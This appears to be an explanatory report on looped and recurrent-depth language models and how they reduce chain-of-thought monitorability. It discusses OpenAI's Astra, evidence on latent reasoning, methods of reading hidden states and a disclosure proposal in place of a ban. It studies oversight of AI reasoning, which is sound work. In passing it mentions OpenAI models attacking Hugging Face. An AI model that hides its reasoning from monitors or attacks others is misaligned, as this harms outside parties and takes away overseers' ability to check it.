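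Solving a Sudoku may require search, but it does not require predicting the consequences of actions. Solving the mazes is closer to planning, and so is finding a path through a graph of about 60 nodes, a task on which Cai and colleagues' model did better than an ordinary transformer. But a correct path does not show whether the network compared several paths. The Sokoban agents remain the best evidence that a recurrent network can learn to plan. In language models, Schwethelm and colleagues could not establish that looping improves reasoning at equal compute. They found no consistent differences on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks, perhaps because their models were too small.

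A developer who refuses recurrence therefore gives up a general increase in hidden computation, and nobody knows how much of it the model would have used for planning.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

These designs became publicly controversial at the start of September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would also make less of its thinking visible. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping.

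Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would publish more about Astra's architecture later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

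On 3 September OpenAI published Astra's system card, its report on the model's capabilities and risks. Sheffield and colleagues cite its finding that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models. They say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

OpenAI has confirmed the drop in monitorability and an upper limit on depth, but the evidence for looping comes from The Information's report and Kahn's account of the replies. Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim of looping to "some reporting" in a paper released after the system card. OpenAI has not published the number of layers or loops, or how much performance they add. The limit on depth is also hard to quantify, because OpenAI never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has.

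Some coverage made the change sound larger than the evidence supports. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes Astra in terms of "neuralese", or reasoning in activations instead of language. The term fits a model that passes its states from token to token for a whole task, but nobody has shown that Astra does this. Running a layer twice takes as much computation as running two layers once, so if looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, as Kahn writes, the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as writing fewer tokens.

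### How much the architecture matters

Pachocki's argument about depth implies that a looped model is no more dangerous than an ordinary model with the same number of steps. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. Each token passes through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer network. Nobody objected when companies made ordinary models deeper.

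Despite the comparison with GPT-4, Astra may be considerably deeper than the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues observe that the depth of open models hardly grew in the years after GPT-4. They think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4 and perhaps shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would take several years. Pachocki also does not say in the short statement how OpenAI counts depth. If the figure covers only one pass through the network, it would not show whether the model passes states between tokens.

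Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called using the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

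The extra computation that looping requires provides some protection against this. Astral Codex Ten notes that a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more computation per token and more tokens, and supposes that OpenAI found the best balance at a few loops. But latent feedback adds almost no computation per token, so this tradeoff would not stop a company from adopting it. The remaining obstacles are in training. For example, applying reinforcement learning to answers that an earlier version of the model generated would first require recomputing the hidden states behind them, and Wang and colleagues have only untested proposals for doing this efficiently. This may delay adoption, but it is an engineering problem that companies have good reason to solve.

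Pachocki doubts that architecture is the main threat to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects that monitoring may become harder for other reasons, and says that strengthening it is a core goal of OpenAI's research. Sheffield and colleagues accept that training by reward can make any model's text less legible, but suspect that the problem will be easier to solve if models stay shallow.

A ban would also be hard to word. A rule against recurrence would cover the open model Kimi-K3, whose recurrent layers make it only moderately deeper than a standard transformer, but not an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers. A limit on opaque serial depth would treat both according to how much hidden computation they allow, but some models score high because of long chains of trivial arithmetic. These problems are a reason to measure how well people can monitor each model instead. However, this can be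 measured only after a company has paid for the training, when it has the strongest reason to use the model.

### Reading latent reasoning

If people could read a model's activations reliably, latent reasoning would be much less of a problem. One simple way to read a looped model is to use its final layers to convert the working state into a predicted token after any loop. Geiping and colleagues use the change in these predictions to decide when to stop looping, and their model needed on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. On a question about doing something harmful, the model's state took especially long to settle at the key word. On numerical problems, the state sometimes followed a circular path.

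Such patterns show where the model does more computation, but not what it is computing. In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for hidden chains of thought in Huginn by tracking when the intermediate and final results of arithmetic problems became readable in its activations. They found only limited evidence of an interpretable sequence of steps, and readings from different layers of the repeated block were inconsistent. Huginn may not reason in such steps, or the method may miss them.

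The evidence from DiffusionGemma was more encouraging, though its design makes it a favourable case. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* claims that Ouro's intermediate states agree better with its final answers than a written chain of thought does. This agreement is useful, but a series of provisional answers does not explain why the model produced a particular one.

Wang and colleagues' work on efficiency offers a different kind of reassurance. They wanted to rebuild the hidden states behind a finished text without repeating the token-by-token calculation. For four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes over the text recovered the stored states with an error of about 1.2%. The rebuilt states led to the same most likely next token 99.88% of the time. The model could have built up a hidden chain about 420 passes long, but three passes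 reproduced almost everything it had computed, so it apparently made little use of the extra depth in these examples.

Developers could therefore test any model with latent feedback by checking whether a few passes over the visible text reproduce its hidden states. If they don't, the model is carrying forward long computations that can't be reconstructed from the text in so few passes. A model that passes this test could still have hidden states that people can't read, and one trained at length with reinforcement learning might use the feedback much more than this small model did.

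### Reporting instead of a ban

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose. It does not ask them to renounce any architecture. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should regularly report how much hidden reasoning or communication their architectures allow, and outside evaluators should verify the reports. Opaque serial depth is the suggested measure. Companies could also report how fast a model's abilities without written reasoning grow compared with its overall abilities.
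2. They should publish their evidence about how well people can monitor their models, ideally including tests that try to make a model reason without showing it in the text. Outside experts should see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, for example every six months.
3. They should publish a policy that states which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They should also disclose how much they invest in these architectures.

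The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Otherwise a company could develop an opaque architecture for a long time before outsiders learned of it. To protect trade secrets, companies would not have to show evaluators the architecture. Evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

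Under the third request, a company could adopt a deeper design if its tests show that people can still monitor the model. This suits people who care more about readable reasoning than about the architecture that produces it. It will not satisfy critics who want a fixed limit, because each company would write its own policy and decide how much monitorability to give up.

Competition makes it hard to leave such decisions to each company. A company that avoids latent feedback takes on the disadvantage alone, while every company benefits if the industry's models remain readable. It also can't tell whether its rivals are holding back too. Astral Codex Ten remarks that, for all anyone knows, Anthropic could have built an ordinary transformer as deep as Astra without telling anyone. With verified reports, each company could hold back on the condition that others did, and companies could see early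 if one had begun to move away from readable text.

Such an agreement would be easiest to reach while it requires developers to give up little performance. The published gains from looping at equal compute range from negative to modest, and those from latent feedback come from models with at most about two billion parameters. If the gains grow with scale, a company that has promised not to use the technique will give up more performance each year. Its competitors will need little time to adopt it, because Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, have published their code, and Cai and colleagues have shown that a developer can add a feedback channel to a finished model.
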